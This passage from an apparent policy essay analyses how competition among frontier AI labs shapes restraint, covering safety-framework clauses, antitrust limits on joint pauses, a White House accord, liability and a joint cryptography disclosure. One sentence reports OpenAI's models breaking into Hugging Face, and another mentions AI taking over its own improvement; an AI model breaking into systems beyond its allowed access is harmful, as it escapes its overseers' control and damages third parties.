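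The other two companies' frameworks allow for looser restraint if rivals don't take similar precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

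Such clauses are understandable, because one company's precautions achieve less if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without any. But the clauses also make each company's standards depend on its rivals' standards. If one near-tied company weakens its safeguards, the others may invoke their own clauses, much as the companies in the example join the race one by one. OpenAI's conditions make this chain of responses harder to start.

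Companies do sometimes pause training on their own. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause in response to a specific failure is easier to justify to investors than a slowdown because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

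Investors matter more when companies are nearly tied, because customers can more easily move to a rival with a slightly better product. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint restraint is easier to sustain when firms care more about profits far in the future, so shareholders who want rapid growth soon would make it harder.

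By November, Dario Amodei was proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Anthropic said it had already taken some first steps voluntarily. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is wary of letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for slowing down. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves its position, but that doesn't explain why the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, as Karpf also mentions.

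### Rules for every company

A law that applies to every company solves the holdout problem within one country. It also preserves parity between companies that are already level, so none has to fear that caution will make it fall behind. Bueno de Mesquita therefore suggests that a company may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

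The American government has shown that it can restrain companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not limit the development of better ones. They also applied to particular models, and when companies are nearly tied, restricting one company's product can put another in the lead.

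On September 29, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

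Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because it has no penalties and sets no speed limit. More safety work would still help somewhat. In the model, if all three companies raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but the companies respond to the added safety by racing harder. Adding a common speed rule to the same safety work lowers the chance to 4 percent.

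Courts can also change what every company gains from speed. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their own future profits, and note that joint restraint would be easier if firms also bore losses to society. Liability for damages is one way to make them bear those losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could deter unsafe release even when the worst outcome is extinction, after which nobody could sue. The same failures of control could also cause smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits, and a company that cannot tell which outcome it is risking has to take those lawsuits into account. Liability applies to each company separately, so it can work without an agreement between them.

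Neither American law nor American courts can directly restrain Chinese developers, who could still act as holdouts.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Without such a law, companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle that states do not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead thinks a court might put a joint pause in that group, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

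The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all resume when they meet set safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because a violation requires an agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are riskier, and a direct agreement between the companies is the riskiest. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence that an agreement exists.

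Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that judges might see catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

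That litigation began on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies largely on statements of support that the other three companies' leaders made publicly on the day the essay appeared. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement among companies to slow down.

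Competition law therefore restricts nearly tied companies the most. A company with a comfortable lead can lawfully use some of it to slow down alone, but nearly tied companies need each other's promise to slow down, and the law may forbid that promise.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, and Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies went further, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

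There are narrower remedies. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

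### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about a much smaller kind of restraint. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

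They did not promise to stop looking for weaknesses or to train less capable models. The statement defends continued testing by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. That gave the two competitors a common point of contact, so neither had to rely only on the other's word. They also supported the government's call to move quickly to newer cryptography without these weaknesses, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

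This restraint was unusually easy because neither company had to delay a product or give up revenue to keep the flaws secret, and both rely on the internet's security. Parity may also have helped, since the companies had made similar discoveries and neither gave up an exclusive advantage by keeping quiet. But outsiders cannot check who has access to the findings, and the statement includes no penalty for abandoning the restraint. A pause in training, by contrast, would require each company to give up something it could use to overtake the other.
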